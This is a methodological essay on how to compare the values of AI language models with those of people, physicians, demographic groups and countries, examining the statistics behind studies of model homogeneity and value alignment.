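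Most of the scores for people come from very few choices. About 70% of the requests concerned the two dimensions, so a person saw roughly 14 relevant requests, or seven per dimension if the split was even. The main analysis excludes all cases where the person chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. An average American's score on each dimension therefore comes from fewer than three choices, while a model's score comes from about 21 requests.

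Under a simple null model, people have no value preferences and choose among the three remaining responses at random. With three choices per dimension, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.24, and people would appear in every corner of the chart. Scores from random choices on 21 requests would have a standard deviation of only 0.09.

If the lowest model scores were at or slightly below the midpoint, the same null model would produce a figure very close to the headline 41%. Three random choices average 0.5 or more in 17 of 27 equally likely cases, or 63%, so the chance of this happening on both dimensions is 0.63², or 40%. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure whether a population has diverse values or no preferences, though this does not mean that people chose at random.

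The 41% is also based on only a lower cut-off, so a person with a score of 1 counts as matched even if every model scores 0.6. That cut-off is the lowest model score, so adding one unusual model could raise the percentage even if the other models' scores stayed the same.

The main analysis leaves out the default answer, which usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave those values two of the four options. This omission is understandable, but it can distort a person's score. Suppose someone sees seven requests on the self-expression dimension and chooses the default answer five times, the self-expression response once and the survival response once. The main analysis scores this person 0.5, although six of the seven choices may have leaned towards self-expression. Including the default answers shifted the human scores towards self-expression, though a substantial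 part of the population in every country remained on the survival side.

People often chose the default answer, which also suggests that typical model output suits more of them than the 41% implies. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, all above the 25% expected by chance. They may have chosen it more for its quality than its values, since the other responses were generated with instructions to express a particular perspective.

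### Choosing a response and writing one

People and models also had different tasks. People chose among responses of two or three sentences. Models wrote freely, and GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or self-expressive than the balanced response. People scored 0.5 whenever they chose the balanced response, but the judge almost always had to pick a side, so an equally balanced answer from a model would usually score 0 or 1.

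The judge's labels matched the researchers' on 80% of English comparisons for the traditional dimension and 89% for the survival dimension. Those comparisons used short responses that the researchers had chosen because they were clearly distinct. A revised version of the judge did about as well on 120 hand-labelled pairs of more ordinary model responses (86% and 78%, respectively). Random errors by the judge would pull scores towards the middle, while a consistent bias, such as treating any mention of inclusivity as self-expression, would push all the models in the same direction.

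The simplest remedy is to have the models choose among the same responses as people. Alternatively, people could write their own responses, and the same judge could score both these and the models' answers. In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues had about 200 people in each country write their preferred responses to four requests, and used these responses to select the value dimensions.

These objections weaken the evidence for the models' shared direction less than they weaken the 41% figure. Zhang and colleagues ran each model 20 times, and nearly all the English scores were in the same quadrant. Each score was based on about 21 requests, so random variation could not produce that pattern. A biased judge could, but the results in other languages make it less likely that bias explains the whole pattern. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way with more spread.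 In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values, although the judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English.

However, models can lean in the same direction without having the same values. For example, models with scores of 0.6 and 0.95 are in the same quadrant but differ considerably. The direction also depends on which response the researchers chose as balanced.

The claim about human diversity needs a further test, such as splitting each person's choices in half and correlating the halves. With 3,000 people per country, such a test would detect even weak consistency. The Community Alignment dataset has more answers per person, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people and a median of 67 each.

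### Is a model a person, a population or an average?

All these comparisons treat one model as the counterpart of one person. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. GPT-4 might be a single individual whose answers vary a little, or a population, with each answer coming from a different member.

One study treated language models both as individuals and as populations. For the individual comparison, it used 1,015,342 people who had taken a personality questionnaire online, and measured how much each respondent tended to agree with statements regardless of content. GPT-4 showed this tendency more strongly than 89% of people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were in the most extreme 0.5%. The population analysis required prompting the models with different personas or fixing their first answer, because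 their ordinary answers varied too little to analyse.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the population view when they compared a model's answer probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans. On this view, each model corresponds to a population, so we would expect two models to have very similar averages if their populations resemble each other.

But repeated answers from one model don't behave like a random sample of the public. If two random samples come from the same population, members of the same sample differ as much, on average, as members of different samples. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended requests. The average distance between text embeddings was 0.10 within a model and 0.18 between models. For the use of headings, the average distance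 was 0.08 within a model and 0.40 between models. Each model thus has stable writing habits, much as a person does, though these distances don't measure its values.

The prompt can also change how much of a population a model covers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four separate answers to a request, the set included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values at once raised these rates to 60% and 53%. Similarly, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models came closer to the spread of human answers on a long-running American survey when asked for the whole distribution than when asked for single answers. A model can therefore have information about a population's diversity that its default answers don't reflect.

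### Models as averages

Some evidence fits a third view, that a model resembles an average of many people. One example is the correlation of 0.99 with the average of 47 people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also found that simulated survey answers were narrower than human ones and used fewer of the available options, even when the simulation covered many different people.

"Average" can mean the most common answer instead of the mean, and this greatly affects agreement. Suppose 60% of people choose option A in every dilemma. Two random people then agree 52% of the time, while two models that always give the most common answer would agree every time. Majority votes from two random panels of 25 people would agree about 74% of the time, and from two panels of 101 people, about 96%. Models could therefore agree often because each one follows the majority.

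*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) supports this explanation. Models' judgements of moral dilemmas were close to people's when people largely agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the models often settled on one judgement, usually "acceptable". The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values covered 81.6% of cases, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

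Comparing a language model to an average person has limits. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls treating the two as equivalent the "average human fallacy". Developers train models on biased collections of text and then tune them to be accurate and helpful, a process that isn't designed to reproduce a typical person.

Two sets of ratings can also correlate highly but differ greatly in level. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and models judged the character of someone who had either disclosed something or kept silent. In one of the two comparisons, the models' average judgements across conditions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But across the wider set of ratings, which included the person's motives, each model typically differed from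 the human average by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale. The models rated the person as more altruistic and less competitive than people did.

### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose the measured profiles of two people correlate at 0.4 on average. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the expected correlation between the average profiles of two separate groups.

| People in each group | Expected correlation between group averages |
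|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 47 | 0.97 |
| 150 | 0.99 |

Whether a correlation of 0.99 between two models is unusual depends on the human comparison. A correlation that high would be extraordinary between two individuals but ordinary between the averages of two groups of 150 people.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, offer a way to choose the group size from data. They use a model to simulate answers to questions with known human results. They then find the largest number of simulated answers, k, for which a confidence interval, widened to allow for the model's errors, still covers the human result on nearly all the questions. If the model consisted of a hidden group of people, k would recover the group's size.

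As a rough example, if 40% of people answer "yes" to a question but the model does so 60% of the time, the model's error is 0.2. A random group of k people has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / k), which equals 0.2 when k is 6, so the model is about as accurate on this question as a group of six. The actual method uses many questions, and its results vary considerably between models and subjects.

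The right comparison depends on how the result will be used. Someone who replaces five human advisers with five models should compare the models with sets of five people, since the concern is how often all five would give the same bad advice. Individuals are also the right reference for the claim that models are more alike than people. Someone who wants to know why the models are alike should compare them with group averages too. If models are no more alike than the averages of large groups, each may reflect what most people prefer, which would fully explain their similarity.

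## Comparison with a professional panel

For a model that gives medical advice, the natural human reference is a panel of doctors. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave the same ethical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians for *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, since retitled *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They measured how far each model was from the physicians' shared priorities and whether the models differed from one another as much as the physicians did.

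### From 50 dilemmas to a priority profile

Each of the 50 cases in their benchmark, ValuePrism, describes a patient and offers two courses of action. In one, a premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain is on a ventilator, and the parents want all treatment to continue. The options are to carry on with intensive care or to remove the ventilator and keep the baby comfortable. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the medical literature, and two physicians reviewed each one. The aim was to find cases in which both options are defensible. In an earlier round with 20 physicians, neither option received more than 70% of the votes in 21 of the 50 cases.

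The 25 physicians all practise in the United States, and most came through academic medical centres. Each answered every case once. The 12 models each came from a different developer, so no developer's models dominate the sample. Each model answered every case ten times, in free text and in the role of an experienced physician. Another model then extracted the decision from each answer.

The analysis uses four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Every option has a tag for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, for example, gets +1 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −1 for autonomy and justice. For case i and value v, the value difference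 Δᵢᵥ is the first option's tag minus the second's. A logistic regression finds the four weights w that best predict a respondent's decisions:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = Σ wᵥΔᵢᵥ,

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing the first option. A softmax then turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

πᵥ = exp(wᵥ / T) / Σ exp(wᵤ / T), with T = 0.262.

The researchers chose T by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and finding the value that recovered those priorities best.

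The shares make the choices look more extreme than they are. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the other does the reverse. The profile fitted to all the physicians' votes gives autonomy 43.7% and beneficence 28.6%. Undoing the softmax gives a difference between the two weights of 0.262 × ln(0.437 / 0.286), or 0.111. The options differ by 2 on each value, so the log-odds of choosing the autonomy option are 2 × 0.111, or 0.222, which is a probability of 56%. GPT-5.2's shares are 6.1% and 67.6%, a ratio of 11 to 1 in favour of beneficence, but they imply that it would still choose the autonomy option 22% of the time.

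### Distance from the panel

Chandak and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model's profile and the pooled physician profile. To find out how much a physician ordinarily differs from the rest of the panel, they also calculated the divergence between each physician's profile and one fitted to the other physicians.

Leaving the physician out matters because including someone in an average of n people multiplies their distance from it by (n − 1)/n. Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a squared distance when profiles are close, so it is multiplied by the square of that factor. Including the physician would therefore understate the divergence by about 8% with 25 physicians and 36% with five. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also leaves out one person at a time, but does so to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. The model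 is tested against each annotator in turn and qualifies as a replacement if it beats at least half of them.

The researchers repeated the leave-one-out calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the panel. The resulting 250,000 distances have a median of 0.053 and a 95th percentile of 0.147. A model's p-value is the share of these distances at least as large as the model's distance. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

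| Respondent | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 | 0.045 |
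| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 | 0.005 |

The last four models exceed the 95th percentile. If models varied around the pooled profile as physicians do, we would expect fewer than one of the 12 to do so.

The verdicts on individual models are less certain. The 250,000 distances come from only 25 people, so the 95th percentile depends mostly on the one or two most unusual physicians. Kimi K2 was within the range when the panel had 20 members. A new version of a model can also change the verdict. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. Those six differences doubled the autonomy share to 12.0% and reduced the distance to 0.141, just inside the range.

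Eight of the 12 models are within the physicians' range, but that doesn't make the models typical as a group. Ten are farther from the pooled profile than the median physician is, and all 12 give autonomy less weight than the pooled profile does. Of the models, Gemini 3 Pro gives autonomy the most weight, at 31.2%, and 17 of the 25 physicians give it more. If models and physicians were interchangeable, the chance that the 17 highest autonomy weights would all belong to physicians is about 1 in 15,000. We picked out autonomy after seeing the data, but the chance is still only about 1 in 1,800 after allowing for the four values and two directions we could have picked. Testing the models one at a time can easily miss a shift they share, and a shared shift away from the human average is a form of distinctive similarity.

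### Shuffling models and physicians

For the second comparison, Chandak and colleagues calculated the divergence between every pair of profiles within each group. The mean divergence was 0.0998 for the 66 pairs of models and 0.1135 for the 300 pairs of physicians, a difference of 0.0137. They then ran a permutation test, randomly splitting all 37 profiles into groups of 12 and 25 and recalculating the absolute difference between the two means. The difference was at least 0.0137 in 69% of 10,000 shuffles (p = 0.69).

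An earlier version of the paper concluded from this test that current models are "not an algorithmic monoculture". The current version says only that the test cannot reject equal diversity, which is all the result supports.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference (models minus physicians) is −0.064 to 0.040. If we hold the physicians' diversity at 0.1135, the models' could be from 0.050 to 0.154, or 44% to 135% of the physicians'. If the shuffled differences are roughly normally distributed, a p-value of 0.69 for the observed difference of 0.0137 implies a standard deviation of about 0.034. A significant result would have required a difference of about 0.068, with the models only 40% as diverse as the physicians. Showing that the groups are about equally diverse would require an equivalence test and probably many more models.

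The shuffle also tests a slightly different hypothesis from the one of interest. Its hypothesis is that models and physicians are interchangeable in every respect, including their average profile, but the average autonomy share is 16% among models and 42% among physicians. Each shuffled group mixes models and physicians, so the gap between their averages adds to the spread within each group. PRIMER-e's *2.5 P-values by permutation*, from a manual for statistical software used in ecology, warns against shuffling labels in this situation. The software's own test moves the groups onto a common centre before shuffling. Another remedy, from *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013), is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error in every shuffle.

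The problem probably doesn't change the conclusion here. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.027, smaller than the 0.034 from the shuffles, as we would expect if the gap between the averages had widened the null distribution. Using 0.027 instead gives a p-value of about 0.6.

### What ten identical answers add

Each model gave 500 answers and each physician 50, but repeating questions improves the precision of the models' profiles less than these counts suggest. As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asking a question again averages out the randomness in a model's answer to that question. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources prediction noise and data noise, and points out that data noise remains even when every answer is deterministic.

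If each case has m answers, and answers to the same case correlate at ρ, the number of answers should be divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the equivalent number of independent answers. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 answers to 350 prompts had a ρ of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent answers. The models in the physician study repeated their answers far more. With ten answers per case and a ρ of 0.95, the design effect is 9.55, and 500 answers are equivalent to about 52 independent ones. A model therefore provides about as much information as one physician. This makes the comparison fairer than the one by Huang and colleagues, whose models took a far longer test than the people did.

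Copying every answer ten times doesn't change the best-fitting weights, so it barely changes the profiles and their divergences, but it does affect the significance tests. Chandak and colleagues tested whether each respondent weights the four values unequally, and found that 10 of 12 models do but only 11 of 25 physicians do. The regression counts a model's ten answers as separate trials, so a perfectly consistent model gets a test statistic ten times as large as a physician who made the same 50 decisions. These counts therefore don't show that models have firmer priorities than physicians.

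Fifty decisions per physician are also too few to estimate a profile precisely. Suppose every case set autonomy against beneficence as sharply as the tags allow, and a physician chose autonomy with probability 56%. The observed percentage would have a standard error of 7 points. An estimate one standard error too low would put the ratio of the autonomy share to the beneficence share at about 0.9, and one standard error too high would put it at about 2.7. In the published profiles, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 1.0 across physicians. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.54 even under this ideal design. Noise therefore accounts for at least 29% of the variance, and probably much more, because the real cases also involve the other two values.

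The models' profiles also contain data noise. But models often make the same judgement about a particular case, which moves their profiles in the same direction, so some of the noise cancels when we compare them with one another. Noise therefore probably inflates the physicians' diversity more than the models', and the physicians' lead of 0.0137 may overstate any real difference in priorities.

Noise in the reference also widens the physicians' range, which makes it easier for a model to fall inside it. The researchers narrowed the range by fitting a hierarchical model, which pulls each respondent's weights towards their group's average, more strongly when there is less data. The same four models fell outside the narrower range with a probability above 0.97, and another four, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a probability above 0.85. However, this analysis also counts ten near-identical answers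 as ten trials, so it understates the uncertainty about where the models are. Using one answer per case from each model would treat the two groups equally.

### How much depends on the value tags

The profiles also depend on which principles each option is tagged as promoting or violating. GPT-5.2, one of the models under test, assigned the original tags. Physicians later retagged the options without seeing the originals. Of the 400 tags, a majority of the physicians confirmed 220 and changed 38. There was no majority for the other 142, so the researchers kept the original tags.

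They then refitted the profiles to the same decisions. Only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order of all four. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable. Seven of the 66 pairs changed order. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the farthest away. The claim that some models are unusually far from the panel is therefore better supported than any statement about what a particular model values most.

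We can avoid the tags by counting how often two respondents make the same decision. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 60% to 92%, and between pairs of physicians from 38% to 82%. Physicians form more pairs, which widens their range. But their overall agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244, implies that the average pair of physicians agreed on about 62% of cases, if the two options were about equally popular overall. That is close to the 60% agreement between the least similar pair of models.

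Models look more alike than physicians in their decisions, but not clearly so in their profiles. Chandak and colleagues point out that models can agree on many decisions and still have distinct priorities. But a patient receives a decision, and four weights estimated from 50 cases leave out much of what determines it. Some of the physicians' disagreement may be due to carelessness, since each answered every case only once. The decisions are public, so anyone could repeat the shuffling test using the share of matching decisions instead of the divergence.

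### One model asked repeatedly

Chandak and colleagues measured variation within each model, which is separate from diversity across models. They used the entropy of the decisions in each case, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models, the median across cases was zero. Among the 20 physicians in the earlier panel, the median was 0.881, which corresponds to a 70–30 split. The models' answers varied hardly more on the cases that divided physicians than on the others.

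Rewording the cases didn't change the decisions much either. In a test of three models, paraphrasing the parts of a case that concern values changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the case unchanged. Reversing those parts, for example by making a patient refuse a treatment instead of requesting it, changed 23%.

Variation across models can exist without variation within each model, and vice versa. Twelve copies of a model that chose at random, 70–30, in every case would have no diversity across models, but they would give patients varied advice. The actual models differ from one another, but each almost always repeats its own answer. If two patients with the same dilemma see different physicians from a panel that splits 70–30, they get the same recommendation 58% of the time, compared with nearly always if both consult the same model. Chandak and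 colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". A hospital that uses a single model gets none of the diversity across models.

### Why everyday dilemmas give a different result

Huang and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.99 between models on dilemmas from Reddit, whereas the clinical profiles differ widely. The choice of cases probably explains much of this difference. The ten values in the Reddit study include some, such as power, that most people rank low when giving advice. The models all tend not to recommend these values, which raises the correlation between every pair. The clinical cases were meant to be evenly balanced, and doctors are expected to respect all four principles, so there is no similar value for the models to agree on ranking low.

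The number of values and questions also matters. By chance alone, correlations between four-value profiles have a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.33 for ten-value profiles, so a few changed decisions can greatly alter a four-value correlation. Disagreements about particular dilemmas also average out over the 15,000 questions in the Reddit study, while many of them still affect a profile based on 50 cases.

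The choice of statistic explains less. Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on how strongly a respondent favours a value, while correlation does not depend on the overall strength of the preferences. But correlations between the clinical profiles also vary widely, with 0.99 between GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 and −0.85 between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat. The softmax exaggerates differences in the weights but preserves their order, which differs between models.

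The published decisions allow a partial check on the role of case selection. If case selection is the main reason the models agree, they should agree much more often on cases where physicians had a clear majority than on closely divided ones.

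## Comparison with demographic groups and countries

The clinical study had a separate profile for each physician, whereas large surveys often provide one average profile for each country, age group or occupation. Averages of large groups differ far less than individuals do, so the same models can look unusually uniform when compared with individual citizens but about as varied as countries are.

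### Splitting the variance

Suppose two countries have four citizens each, who rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of country A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Citizens of country B | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All eight citizens | – | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| The two country averages | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
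| Four models | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The total variance of 2.75 is the sum of 2.5 within countries and 0.25 between them. The between-country share, known as the intraclass correlation, is 0.25/2.75, or 9%. The variance among the four models is 0.25, which is one-eleventh of the variance among citizens and equal to the variance between countries.

Random errors make the between-country share look smaller than it is, because they add to the variance within countries but largely cancel in a national average. If half of the within-country variance of 2.5 were error, the true share would be 0.25/(0.25 + 1.25), or 17%.

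Correlations between whole profiles depend on the level of aggregation in the same way. Suppose the variation in a person's profile has three independent parts: 5 units from priorities that all people share, 1 from the country and 9 from the individual. Country differences then account for one-tenth of the variation between people. The correlation between two profiles is the variation they share divided by the total variation in each.

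| Profiles compared | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two people from different countries | 5/15 | 0.33 |
| Two people from the same country | 6/15 | 0.40 |
| Averages of two countries | 5/6 | 0.83 |

Two models that correlate at 0.8 would be twice as alike as two compatriots and slightly less alike than two countries.

### How alike countries are

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) provides the best-known evidence for a shared ordering of values. Respondents rated more than 50 specific values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi averaged these ratings into the ten basic values that later studies of language models also used. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers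 in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54.

Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest in all three sets of samples, and power ranked last. Schwartz and Bardi measured agreement by correlating each nation's profile with the average of the other nations in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

These figures are higher than the correlation between two countries would be, because averaging over many countries cancels most of what is peculiar to each. If countries vary independently around a common profile, the correlation between two of them is roughly the square of their correlation with the average, or about 0.81 to 0.85.

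By this standard, models seem to agree with one another about as much as countries do. Most pairs of models in Huang and colleagues' study correlated above 0.85 on a questionnaire covering the same ten values, and the eight open models we compared earlier had a mean rank correlation of about 0.6. Schwartz and Bardi report median rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.91, which imply about 0.67 to 0.83 between two countries. Those eight models were therefore somewhat less alike than countries, though the same three values ranked highest. The questionnaires differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that models agree on these values more than national averages do.

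Demographic groups can correlate just as closely and still differ in ways that matter. The average teacher and the average student correlate at 0.93, yet they differ significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers give more weight to security, tradition and conformity, and students to hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi think these differences are to be expected given the two groups' ages and circumstances.

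A high average correlation can also hide a group that orders its values differently. The African student samples correlated at only 0.73 with the worldwide average but at 0.94 with the average of the other African samples. Black African teachers and students rated conformity above every other value and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Noise explains some of the distance from the worldwide average, because respondents in a few of these samples did not clearly distinguish several values, but it can't explain why the African samples agreed so well with one another.

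Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three instruments to examine agreement on values within and across countries. The nearly 170,000 participants were students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries and World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. Values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important everywhere, with high agreement. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for measuring a culture's shared outlook.

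### Distance on specific questions

Countries look less alike when researchers compare answers to specific questions. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) measures cultural distance with the fixation index, a statistic from population genetics. The index is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, which is the same as the between-country share in the first table. For two countries with groups of equal size, the index is 0.11 if a third of one group and two-thirds of the other answer "yes" to a question. It is 0 if both groups answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one says "yes" and everyone in the other says "no".

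The index, averaged over many questions from the World Values Survey with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries, gives a distance from the United States of 0.026 for Canada, 0.046 for Great Britain, 0.115 for Japan and 0.150 for China. Egypt is the farthest, at 0.234. So even when Americans are compared with Egyptians, most of the variation in answers is among people from the same country.

These distances are compatible with the correlations of about 0.9 because the studies measured different things. Schwartz and Bardi compared the order of ten broad values, while Muthukrishna and colleagues compared answers to questions such as how often people attend religious services. Two countries can both rank benevolence above power and still disagree about religion. A researcher who compares models should therefore use a human reference based on the same kind of measure, whether broad values or specific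 questions.

The choice of groups also matters, because a set of models that looks diverse compared with American regions could look uniform compared with Indian ones. The average distance between regions is 0.11 within India, 0.09 within the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. Regions of India are, on average, about as far apart as the United States and Japan.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also warn against reading too much into distance from a single country. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but they are 0.261 from each other. Similarly, models that are all far from the human average may also be far from each other.

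### Answering styles and translation

National averages can differ because people use rating scales differently. *From happiness to meaning*, a review of research on well-being, reports that people's use of response scales and their tendency to agree with statements vary systematically across cultures. If the same happens with questions about values, countries will look more different than they are.

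Researchers have handled this problem in several ways. Schwartz and Bardi shifted every sample's ratings to a common mean of 4, which affects comparisons of a single value between countries but not the correlations between countries' ratings. Strack and Dobewall used a survey of 33 European countries to estimate the variance due to the tendency to agree separately from the variance due to two dimensions of values. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles as an explanation for their results, along with reference-group effects, which arise when people rate themselves against their compatriots.

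Muthukrishna and colleagues took a more drastic approach and merged graded answers. "Very important" and "rather important" became one answer, and the two negative options became another. This prevents a tendency to choose extreme answers from creating cultural distance. It also hides real differences in degree, so two countries where people consider family important look identical even if people in one feel much more strongly about it.

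Translation is a further concern, because a word for a value rarely has an exact equivalent in another language. Schwartz and Bardi, whose respondents used 39 language versions, argue that the translations amount to slightly different sets of items, so similar results across languages suggest that the ordering of values doesn't depend much on the wording.

Their test of item choice is less reassuring. They randomly split the items for each value into two halves, scored the ten values from each half, and repeated this 20 times. After a correction for length, the two sets correlated at 0.82 on average. That is close to our estimate for two countries, so changing the items could reorder the values about as much as changing the country. Some of the agreement between countries may therefore arise because respondents rated the same items. However, when 200 Israeli students completed this survey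 and a very different questionnaire, the two average profiles correlated at 0.95.

### Groups and countries as yardsticks for models

Comparisons of language models with population groups became common in 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. They found a mismatch about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Reporting the distance this way was useful because readers could compare it with a familiar gap between two groups of people.

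*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, extended the method to countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to consider a particular country's perspective, the model gave answers closer to that country's, but sometimes relied on stereotypes to do so. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closest to those of that language's speakers.

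Later work has made matches between models and demographic groups or countries harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that models can seem close to a group merely because the group's answers are evenly spread. Some group is also always nearest to a model, even if it is far away, and two models can have the same nearest country without being close to each other. Newer studies have therefore begun to compare distributions of individual answers, as the Community Alignment survey did in five countries.

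### 106 models and 95,000 people

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison with countries. They tested 23 closed models and 83 open ones on 242 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which has about 95,000 valid respondents. They put each question to each model in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and position in a hierarchy. Each model therefore received about 150,000 queries.

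The researchers then converted the answers of people and models into scores on the ten basic values. Each model became a cloud of profiles, with one for each context, and each country became a cloud with one for each respondent. To compare two clouds, they used the Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. For clouds with a bell-curve shape, it has an exact formula:

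W₂² = ‖μₘ − μₕ‖² + Tr( Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½ ).

Here μₘ and μₕ are the average profiles of the model and the human group. The covariance matrices Σₘ and Σₕ describe how much each of the ten scores varies and how the scores vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the averages are, and the second measures how much the two distributions differ in spread and shape.

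For a single value, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose a model has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Then W₂² is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, and W₂ is about 0.45. The difference in means contributes 80% of the squared distance.

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from their nearest country. About 91.9% of the squared gap came from the difference in means. For 11 of 21 representative models, the total variance of the cloud was smaller than for any national group. The researchers call the overall pattern "value crystallization" and conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealized set of values instead of reflecting human diversity.

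### Prompts are not people

The finding about 11 of 21 models compares two kinds of variation. A country's cloud shows how much its citizens differ from one another, whereas a model's cloud shows how much one respondent's answers change with the situation described in the prompt. The human equivalent of a model's cloud would be one person answering the survey 625 times while imagining different circumstances. That person's answers would probably also vary less than a nation's, and no one would conclude from this that people lack diversity.

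The size of a model's cloud also depends on the contexts that the researchers chose. Milder pressures would have made it smaller and harsher ones larger. With the contexts they chose, ten of the 21 models varied at least as much as the least varied national group.

The threshold of 0.484 has a similar problem, because it comes from pairs of populations. Suppose we tested a person who always gave the same answers and whose profile matched their country's average. The difference in means would be zero, but the person's cloud would be a single point, so W₂ would equal the spread of the country's cloud. According to Zhang and colleagues, people's average distance from the global human mean is 0.527, so the average squared distance is at least 0.527², or 0.278. If a tenth of that lies between countries, the typical spread within a country is at least 0.50. By this measure, the person would typically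 be farther from their own country than any two countries are from each other.

This effect explains little of the models' distance from people, because nearly all of that distance comes from the difference in means. Of the 22 models in the main table (the text counts 21), 20 are farther from the human mean than the average person is. Still, the effect shows that exceeding the threshold is not in itself a sign of inhuman values.

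### Far from people is not close to each other

The 91.9% describes how far models are from people, but convergence depends on how far models are from one another. Sweden and Colombia illustrate the difference. Models could all be far from the human mean and still be far from one another if they differ from it in different directions.

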